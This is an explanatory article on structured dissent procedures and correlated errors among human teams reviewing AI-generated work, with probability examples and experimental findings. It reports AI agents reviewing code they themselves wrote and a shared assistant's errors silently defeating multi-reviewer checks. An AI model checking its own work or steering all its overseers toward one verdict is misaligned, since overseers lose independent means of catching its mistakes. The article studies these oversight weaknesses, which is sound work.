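# Structured dissent procedures for human teams overseeing AI-generated work

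## What is structured dissent, and why might reviewers of AI work need it?

A structured dissent procedure is a fixed rule or role that makes a group produce, hear or record disagreement before it decides. The best-known example comes from the Catholic Church, which for centuries appointed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood. Companies, forecasters, armies and hospitals use many others. All are meant to stop a group from approving something merely because its members heard each other approve it.

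AI systems now write a great deal of code, analysis and research, and organisations often have one or more people review that work before it is used. How much a second or third reviewer adds depends on independence, which means that knowing one reviewer got an item wrong doesn't help predict whether another will. Independent reviewers may still agree most of the time if they are good at the job. Structured dissent might protect that independence, but few researchers have tested it on teams reviewing open-ended AI output. Most of the evidence comes from business cases, forecasting panels and laboratory puzzles.

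### How groups lose disagreement

Conformity is the tendency to match one's stated judgement to other people's. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length. The task was easy, yet some of them gave a plainly wrong answer after hearing everyone else in the room give it. People who conform may hide their own view to avoid friction, or they may change their mind because they reasonably think so many people are unlikely to be wrong. The choice of remedy depends on which happened, because a secret ballot can reveal a hidden view but not one that the person has given up.

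In the early 1970s, Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when a close-knit group comes to value agreement above realistically assessing its options. Members stop raising doubts, and a few may appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

A group can also go wrong without anyone feeling pressure to agree. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a faculty post. Each participant saw six attributes of every candidate, four that everybody saw and two that nobody else did, so each group had ten attributes per candidate in total. The right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings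 across all ten, but each participant's own six made another candidate look better. All three members chose correctly in only 15 of the 46 groups that discussed the choice without help. On average, those 46 groups mentioned fewer than two of the six privately held facts about the right candidate.

Such groups spend most of their discussion on what everyone already knows. Córdova and colleagues draw three explanations from earlier research: people lose track when there are many attributes to compare, quiet members never report what they know, and the group settles on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives. Reviewers of a long technical document are often in a similar position, since one may understand the data and another the method.

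### The procedures

Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, red teams and pre-mortems all stage an argument that might not otherwise happen. In devil's advocacy, the group assigns one member to attack the favoured option, whatever that member believes. The advocate can look for weak assumptions and missing evidence without proposing another plan. Dialectical inquiry takes more work because two sides argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions. The group must then decide which assumptions to accept, and may end up with a plan that neither side proposed.

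A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan or system as an opponent would, for example by trying to break into a company's network. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides security work among the three roles in its title, and a red team is the breaker. In a pre-mortem, members imagine that a plan has failed and write down why. Because the exercise assumes failure, a member can name a weakness without seeming disloyal to the plan. Members normally write alone before they share their reasons, so a pre-mortem also partly resembles procedures that keep judgements separate.

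The Delphi method is the most elaborate of these. Members give anonymous estimates in rounds. Between rounds, a coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and anyone may then revise their own. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank and eloquence. In the nominal group technique, members meet but write down their ideas or judgements alone before sharing, discussing and voting on them. In a blind check, a second person checks the work without knowing the first checker's conclusion. For example, a second nurse might calculate a drug dose from the prescription before looking at the first nurse's figure.

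Written dissent protects people who already disagree with a decision. It gives a team member the right to record an objection beside the decision, as a judge does with a minority opinion, and some versions also require whoever made the decision to reply. The procedure relies on authentic dissent, which is disagreement voiced by someone who holds the view. It helps when someone has noticed a problem but expects to suffer for mentioning it. If nobody has doubts, it produces nothing, whereas a devil's advocate can still attack a plan that everybody likes.

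### How much AI work people now review

The clearest figures come from software, because programmers normally submit each change to shared code as a "pull request" for someone else to approve. AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counted 110 million such requests that month, about six times the March number.

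Code reviewers have struggled to keep up since AI-assisted coding arrived. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% found it easier. Nearly half said they failed more often than before to review as thoroughly as they wanted, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". These are self-reports from a single company, and only about 9% of those invited took part, but activity records point the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They found that after AI agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew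 more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

Reviewing AI work is difficult partly because writing a change now takes much less effort than checking one. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the open-source project Apache DataFusion went from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October, with one account submitting 12 in under three hours. Lamb complains that much of the AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem. A reviewer who only confirms that such code runs will approve it.

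The number of research papers has seen a similar rise, though the figures don't separate papers that AI wrote from papers it helped with. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes part of the increase to AI tools. On October 1, arXiv began limiting each author's submissions, but the total that month still reached a record 42,152 (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

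### Two threats to independence

Reviewers can influence one another in the ways familiar from the work of Asch and Janis and from hidden-profile experiments. A single AI system can also influence every reviewer on a team, even if the reviewers never meet.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Of those who described their current use, 79% used it to help them understand a change and guide their reading. This help may well be good, and most respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output or advice. It arises most obviously in an AI-as-advisor workflow, where a person sees the AI's answer before deciding.

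A team of three reviewers loses one check if one of them over-relies on a tool the others don't use, but it can lose all three on the same item if they use a shared model, meaning an AI model that every reviewer consults. Córdova and colleagues note that organisations have begun to place shared assistants in team workspaces, so this arrangement is becoming common.

Working at separate desks, or even for separate employers, may not make reviewers independent. Ghanem treats independence as a relation between two roles, such as the author of some code and the person checking it, so a checker can be independent of one author but not of another. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Ghanem also points out that IEEE 1012, a widely used engineering standard, treats a checking organisation as independent if it is technically, managerially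 and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations could meet all three conditions but license the same model, and so have the same blind spots. This is mostly argument so far. Ghanem cites measurements of models making the same mistakes, but presents the wider claim, that AI systems building, defending and attacking software will fail together, as a hypothesis still to be tested.

Review is further complicated when the AI that advises the reviewers also did the work, because reviewers who rely on its advice are depending on it to find its own mistakes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

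The classic procedures address influence between reviewers, the only one of the two threats their inventors had to consider. Delphi hides who gave which answer, the nominal group technique delays discussion, and a blind check conceals the first checker's conclusion. A reviewer can follow any of these rules while using an AI assistant.

AI advice also seems likely to produce the sort of conformity that a secret ballot cannot undo. People hide their doubts from a colleague because they fear a quarrel or a bad reference, but they have little reason to fear such things from an assistant. A reviewer who adopts its answer has probably come to believe it, and will repeat it in private as readily as in public. This conformity is also harder to notice than deference to a boss, which anyone in a meeting can see, because reviewers who submit matching verdicts separately appear to confirm each other's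 judgment.

### Three reviewers and a wrong exclusion rule

An invented case shows how the two threats work. A city council has paid for a job-training programme, and an AI agent has written a statistical report on whether the programme raised earnings. A statistician, the programme's manager and a finance officer must all approve the report before the council votes on more money. All three have the same AI assistant open while reading.

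The report wrongly excludes participants who had no earnings record after twelve months. The rule takes up one line of the methods section and looks like routine data cleaning, but the programme's staff opened an earnings record only when a participant reported having a job. The rule therefore removes everyone who went through the programme and stayed unemployed. The comparison group's figures come from tax files, which include people without work and count them as earning nothing.

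Suppose 200 people took the training. After a year, 120 of them have jobs paying an average of $2,000 a month, and the other 80 earn nothing. The report shows average earnings of $2,000 for participants because it leaves out the 80. The correct average is $1,200. If the comparison group is otherwise fair and averages $1,400, the programme has left people $200 a month worse off, while the report shows a gain of $600.

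Together, the three reviewers know enough to catch this. The manager knows how staff keep the records, and the statistician knows how an average changes when the zeros are missing from one side of a comparison. Neither piece of knowledge is enough alone, so the report is a small hidden profile. Influence between reviewers could keep the problem hidden. For example, if the statistician opens the meeting by calling the methods sound, the manager may never think the record-keeping worth mentioning.

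Now suppose there is no meeting. Each reviewer reads the report alone and asks the assistant whether the exclusion rule is reasonable. The assistant replies each time that analysts commonly drop incomplete records. That is generally true, but dropping them is wrong in this case. Each reviewer approves the report, so the council receives three approvals that rest on the same bad answer, even though the reviewers never conferred.

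## How much protection is lost when reviewers make the same mistakes?

In the job-training example, a city council received three approvals that all relied on the same bad answer from an AI assistant. Three independent approvals would have been strong evidence that the report was sound. We can compare the two cases using simple probability. The difference depends on how often reviewers miss the same flaws and how many must object to block the work.

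### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for asking more people. He considered a group that chooses between two answers, one of them right, by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than half, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (with an odd number of members in each, to rule out ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

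Under the theorem, if each member is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five, and 98.8% in a group of eleven. If members are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and say it leads to the theorem's misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. For example, jurors hear the same witnesses, so if a witness lies convincingly, a bigger jury just contains more people who believe the lie. Under weaker assumptions, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that large crowds still do better than small groups but remain fallible.

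### The effective number of reviewers

Error correlation, written r, is 0 when two reviewers' mistakes are independent and 1 when they always make the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, the second misses 20% of the flaws the first missed when r is 0, and 60% of them when r is 0.5.

The effective number of reviewers is how many fully independent reviewers a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

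Here n is the size of the panel and r is the average correlation between pairs of members. The formula comes from calculating how much a panel's average judgement varies by chance. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance by n, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel. Correlated mistakes cancel less, so the variance shrinks only as much as it would with a smaller independent panel.

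| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 1.22 |

A panel's effective number of independent reviewers can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between reviewers' errors, however large the panel is. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reviewers are worth slightly less than two independent ones, so an organisation would usually gain more by lowering the correlation than by hiring another reviewer.

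This number is a useful shorthand, but it doesn't give the chance that every reviewer will miss a flaw. Two panels with the same average correlation can still differ in how often all their members fail at once.

### Why people who work apart make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation could describe this kind of shared failure. They studied a safety technique in which separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's output. They showed that, contrary to engineers' hopes, isolating the teams generally wouldn't make the versions fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

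They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, because seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely. Similarly, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. For two programs written in the same way, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty.

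Ghanem writes a more general version of this result for an author and a checker:

chance that a flaw escapes = (author's average flaw rate × checker's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the checker misses more flaws on the same tasks where the author makes more of them. For example, an AI author might put a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, while a human checker misses 10% of flaws in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the averages are 10% and 30%, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 3% for the share of tasks that end up with an undetected flaw. The true figure is 4.6%, because most of the flaws are in the hard tasks, where the checker misses more of them. The extra 1.6 percentage points are the covariance, which arises here even though the checker has never consulted an AI.

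Ghanem argues that the covariance grows when the author and checker rely on the same model, because a model is unlikely to flag the kinds of flaws it tends to produce.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the study.

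Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 127 cases. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Three points are in a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but other students allowed for only one of these. The joint failures weren't confined to either university, so having the same teachers can't explain them.

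The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warn that other problems might give different results, though they note that their most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that redundancy still helped when Knight and Leveson grouped their versions into threes that decided by majority. The groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

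Covariance can also be negative if the checker is strongest where the author is weakest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods and showed that the difference in methods could reduce joint failures.

The same reasoning applies to people looking for faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from an experiment on railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and another 36 tested it, looking for the same 16 planted faults. On average, a code reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. The researchers estimated that two code readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with 18.1% if their misses were independent.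 A reader and a tester would both miss 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent.

So adding a tester to a code reader helped more than adding a second reader, even though testers did worse on their own. The mixed pair did better than two readers in both programs the students checked, but it did better than independent mistakes would predict in only one. There were so few faults that beating the prediction may have been luck.

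### Three reviewers and one shared model

Sharing an AI assistant gives reviewers another reason to miss the same flaws. Suppose three people review some AI-written work, and each, working alone, misses 20% of flaws. They all have the same AI assistant, which misses 10%. One objection blocks approval, so a flaw gets through only if all three miss it. If the reviewers ignore the assistant and work independently, they let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of flaws.

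Now suppose each reviewer adopts the assistant's verdict half the time, at random, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Each reviewer now misses only 15% of flaws, but the team does worse:

- The assistant misses 10% of flaws. For these, each reviewer has a 50% chance of copying the mistake and a further 10% chance of making it unaided, or 60% in total. All three miss the flaw 21.6% of the time.
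- The assistant catches the other 90%. Each reviewer then has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, and all three miss it 0.1% of the time.

The team lets through 2.25% of flaws, nearly three times as many as before. Two independent reviewers who each missed 15% would let through the same share, so this team has in effect lost one of its three members. Getting back to about 0.8% would take five reviewers who deferred half the time.

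If all three reviewers always defer to the assistant, they let through the 10% of flaws that it misses. A manager who tested the reviewers one at a time would see each one's miss rate fall from 20% to 15% to 10% as they deferred more, and might well encourage them to defer.

The results are quite different if the team decides by majority vote, which lets a flaw through when at least two reviewers miss it.

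| How reviewers use the assistant | Each reviewer misses | Team misses if one objection blocks | Team misses under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Defer half the time | 15% | 2.25% | 9.0% |
| Always defer | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under majority vote, the shared model makes little difference, and partial deference helps slightly. Majority vote gives a different result from letting any one reviewer stop the work only when exactly one reviewer spots a flaw, because the others can then outvote that person. This happens for 9.6% of flaws when reviewers are independent, 6.75% when they defer half the time, and none when they always defer. A shared model therefore reduces protection most where a procedure relies on a lone dissenter, such as a second checker with the power to stop the work.

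When reviewers share a model and decide by majority vote, adding reviewers eventually stops helping. If everyone defers to the model half the time, a panel of seven misses about 7.3% of flaws, and larger panels miss more, approaching 10%. When the model is wrong, each reviewer has a 60% chance of being wrong too, so a bigger panel is more likely to produce a wrong majority. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's software examples, the system was likewise most reliable with seven versions.

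Condorcet's theorem requires reviewers to be independent and competent at the same time, but *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a "fundamental tension" between the two conditions. The reviewers here are an example. Each catches 85% of all flaws, which makes them competent, but their errors are correlated. Their errors are independent among only the flaws that the assistant missed, but on those flaws they are wrong more often than right.

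The miss rates in this example are invented. The calculation assumes that the assistant gives every reviewer the same verdict and that its misses are unrelated to what people find difficult. It also assumes that reviewers are no more likely to defer to it on hard items than on easy ones, and that their misses are independent when they use their own judgement.

These results depend heavily on the assumption about the reviewers' own judgement. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of one half of the flaws and 35% of the other half. The average is still 20%, but the team now lets through 2.15% of flaws without using the assistant. Deferring half the time raises that only to 2.5%. Partial deference therefore does much less damage to a team whose members already tend to miss the same flaws, although full deference still lets through 10%. The damage would be greater if the assistant also tended to miss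 those flaws.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound work, a rule that lets any one of them block approval will hold up about 14% of it. A team might reasonably prefer a majority vote for work where delays are harmful and mistakes are easy to fix.

### Counting one opinion three times

Reviewers also disagree less often when they defer. In the example with equally difficult flaws, three independent reviewers split over 48% of the flaws. This share falls to 31.5% if they defer half the time, and to zero if they always defer.

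Good independent panels disagree more often than people might expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet at least two advisers are outvoted about 61% of the time. If a large panel almost never disagrees, its members may therefore be making the same mistakes, or the questions may just be easy.

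Someone who sees only the verdicts can easily treat unanimity as proof that a report is sound. Suppose one in five reports like the council's has a serious flaw, and reviewers never object to a sound one. If all three reviewers follow an assistant that misses 10% of serious flaws, a report they approve has about a 1 in 41 chance of being seriously flawed. If the council wrongly assumed that each reviewer independently missed 10% of these flaws, it would estimate the chance at about 1 in 4,000.

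That mistake is an example of correlation neglect, the habit of counting repeated information as fresh evidence. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2017) tested it by paying people to estimate an unknown number accurately. Four computers each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. One group of 47 people received all four estimates. Another 47 received the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one from a different computer. These participants knew how the averages were calculated, so they could work out the original four estimates.

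For example, if the first computer's estimate was 100 and the other three were all 60, the screen would show 100, 80, 80 and 80. Someone who worked out the original estimates and averaged them would answer 70. Someone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would answer 85, because the first computer's estimate is included in all of them.

Enke and Zimmermann scored people's answers on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the group that received the separate estimates. Higher stakes barely helped, with a median of 0.65 in a version where participants earned nearly twice as much on average. But in a simpler version that still had overlapping information, the median was 0.

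Enke and Zimmermann found that most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the correlation had a large effect. Groups may not correct this error on their own. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which small groups, like individuals, often treated correlated signals as independent.

The council might therefore do better if someone told it that all three reviewers had asked the same assistant about the exclusion rule. Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment knew exactly where their information overlapped, but the council can't tell from three signatures on an approval form that the reviewers shared a source.

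## Does assigning someone to disagree improve a group's decision?

Three reviewers may all approve a report without looking for a reason to reject it, so an obvious remedy is to assign someone to look for one. In most experiments, groups with an assigned critic have made better decisions than groups that talked until they agreed. But people seem to think more openly, and to share more of what they know, when a colleague really disagrees with them than when someone has been assigned to disagree. The participants in these experiments were mostly choosing a business plan or a job candidate, and none of them used AI.

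### Assigned dissent against consensus

In the best-known early comparison, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a company case by one of three methods. In devil's advocacy, half of the group wrote a recommendation, the other half attacked it, and the first half revised it until both could accept it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half also wrote a rival recommendation. Consensus groups discussed the case and looked for an answer everyone could support. The first two methods led to better recommendations than consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied.

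Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers and again found that groups using either conflict method made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Members of the conflict groups also reported rethinking their own assumptions more. The two conflict methods did equally well.

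Conflict may help partly because it stops a group from settling for a compromise between its members' first thoughts. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members produced individually. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member.

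Researchers disputed for years whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to settle the matter by pooling the results of earlier studies, and reached different conclusions from a previous review of the same studies. Schwenk published a second meta-analysis in 1990. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, reviewed two decades of research and concluded that both methods improve on an expert's unchallenged advice. In their own experiment, groups that used devil's advocacy considered more options and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on the expert.

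The widest review since then, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), covers 52 studies from the fifty years after the first well-known paper on dialectical inquiry. Experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations favour dialectical inquiry. Most of the experimental groups were students with no leader, whereas the field studies involved practising managers and their superiors. Case studies also usually lack a comparison group, so some of the success credited to the method may be due to a good leader.

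To use dialectical inquiry on finished work, reviewers would need a rival version of the work. For the job-training report, one side could treat a missing earnings record as missing data, and the other could treat it as a sign that the person has no job. The two analyses would give very different average earnings, so the reviewers would have to find out which assumption was true. This would expose the mistake clearly, but somebody would first have to pick out that assumption from all the others in the report.

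### Costs in goodwill and time

In the experiment with middle managers, people whose groups used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry were less willing to accept the final decision than people in consensus groups. With all three methods, groups made faster and better decisions as they gained experience, and their members reacted more favourably.

In a student thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, Kasi (2018) reports a similar trade-off. Kasi put 148 people into groups of four for "Lost at Sea", an exercise in which players rank salvaged items by their usefulness for survival. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate gave more accurate answers, but their members felt less cohesive. Their trust in one another didn't change significantly. Kasi suggests that the method may suit groups that meet once better than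 people who have to keep working together.

Devil's advocacy can also be slow. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups that used devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

Criticism of AI-written work might cause less offence because no colleague wrote it. But a colleague may have spent days directing the AI agent and told others that the result was sound, and the experiments on business cases can't show how such a person would react.

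### Nemeth's case for authentic dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. Nemeth describes the two main experiments behind this view in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, groups of four considered how much to award an injured person for pain and suffering. Partitions separated the participants, who communicated only by computer. Everyone favoured a low award, below $150,000, and read messages that seemed to come from the other three but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the other members always appeared to agree with the participant, while the third either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others read the same arguments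 but knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and gave balanced attention to the two sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Hearing the devil's advocate may have made them feel that they had tested their view and could trust it. If reviewers react the same way, a staged objection could make them more confident in a bad report.

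The second experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, published, tested whether it matters what the advocate really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds of typed messages. One member secretly worked for the experimenters and disagreed with the rest, using the same script in each of four conditions:

- The dissenter disagreed without anyone having asked for it.
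- The experimenter asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate, and the others didn't know the dissenter's own view.
- The experimenter made the same request, and the others knew that the dissenter really agreed with them.
- The experimenter made the same request, and the others knew that the dissenter believed the arguments anyway.

Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than participants in the other three conditions. The devil's advocate's own beliefs made no difference.

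In the first and last conditions, the dissenter held the same belief and made the same arguments, and everybody knew it. Only the experimenter's request differed, so insincerity can't fully explain why devil's advocates had less effect. Nemeth suggests that people behave differently towards someone they know is playing a part, because there is no point in trying to change an actor's mind. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth similarly says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

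*Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from Sunstein and Hastie's 2015 book on group decisions, gives another reason to doubt appointed critics. They have little incentive to press hard, because they have done their job even if the group refutes every objection. This can't explain Nemeth's results, since the scripts were the same, but it could make devil's advocates even less effective in real meetings.

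Neither of Nemeth's experiments shows that authentic dissent helps a group reach the right decision. An award for pain and suffering has no correct value, and a person who thinks of more solutions to a management problem won't necessarily choose a good one. Participants also read prepared messages on a screen, which may be quite unlike arguing with a colleague who can respond. The 2001 study compared kinds of dissenter, so it doesn't show whether a devil's advocate is better than no dissenter.

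### When nobody starts with the right answer

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real and assigned disagreement among 201 employees and managers. The researchers formed three-person groups whose members either all favoured the same option or were split two to one, and had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy. They tested whether groups would look mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did, apparently in part because it made people less confident.

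A group that looks at more balanced information may still make the wrong choice. It is hard to tell whether disagreement itself improves decisions, because a group whose members favour several options is more likely to include someone who is right. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) designed an experiment to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who is right.

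Three-person groups of students had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes of each candidate. Among those six, the best candidate had three good points and three bad ones, while every other candidate had four good and two bad. In preliminary tests, 87% of people with all the facts picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of people who had only one student's share of the facts.

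The students studied their information, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed back their papers. The experimenters used these preferences to form some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. They told each group that its members knew different things and that one candidate was clearly the best. Other groups received all the facts from the start.

| How the group began | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
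|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

So disagreement seemed to help even when every member was wrong. Groups split two to one did about as well as groups whose three members each favoured a different candidate.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the higher success rate of groups that disagreed to fuller discussion, based on their analysis of the videotapes. Groups that agreed had little to talk about. Their discussions lasted 15 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for groups that disagreed, and they mentioned 54% of the available facts, compared with 71%. In one such group, the members named their favourite and chose it without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Members who disagreed had to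 defend their choices, so they talked more about all the candidates, including the one nobody had wanted. When no member had initially preferred the best candidate, groups that disagreed mentioned 58% of the facts about that candidate, compared with 46% in groups that agreed.

The way the experimenters divided the facts probably helped too. Each student knew two faults of every wrong candidate that the other two didn't, so a student who argued against another's favourite was likely to tell them something new.

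A mistaken objection could help reviewers in the same way. Suppose the programme's manager wants to reject the job-training report because 120 people seems too small a sample. The sample size isn't the report's real problem, but the objection might lead the statistician to ask what happened to the other 80 people who took the training, and the manager would know.

The evidence that disagreement helps when everybody is wrong is fairly weak. The difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the experimenters couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. About three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed and were all wrong still chose the wrong candidate. Having one member who was right made a larger difference, even though that person had no more information than the others and couldn't prove the point alone.

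Earlier experiments gave conflicting results, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave some groups information meant to divide them between two wrong options. Only 12% of these groups found the right answer, compared with 24% of groups whose information pointed everyone to the same wrong option. This may have been a poor test, because at most 15 of 57 groups had the mix of opinions that Stasser and Titus intended. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, 50% of groups with a three-way split found the right answer, compared with only 5% of groups with a lone dissenter. There were three options, so a three-way split always included somebody who was right.

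Real disagreement can also do harm. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disagreement about strategy among companies' top managers. They found that its overall effects were negative: it damaged relationships and disrupted the exchange of information it is supposed to encourage.

The managers in those studies disagreed about what their company should aim for, and some may have had careers or departments to protect. The students choosing a pilot shared a goal and knew that a right answer existed. A review team could resemble either group. If all three reviewers of the job-training report only want to know whether it is correct, disagreement should help them find out. But the programme's manager may want the council to renew the funding, and could treat a question about the missing participants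 as an attack.

### When an assigned critic is still worth having

When all of a team's members agree, the relevant comparison is between an assigned critic and no critic, and the evidence on that comparison is more favourable to assigning one.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on a hidden profile in the form of a murder mystery. They asked one member of each experimental group to question assumptions, probe the others' thinking and encourage them to think differently (Roberto, 2012). These groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely, but they also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues advise managers to use the technique only in teams already used to constructive criticism.

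They also caution that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. This matters for AI-generated work, which can make a wrong answer look very well supported. It is also unclear how the devil's advocates helped, because the researchers didn't observe them during the discussions. They may have raised good objections or just kept everyone talking longer.

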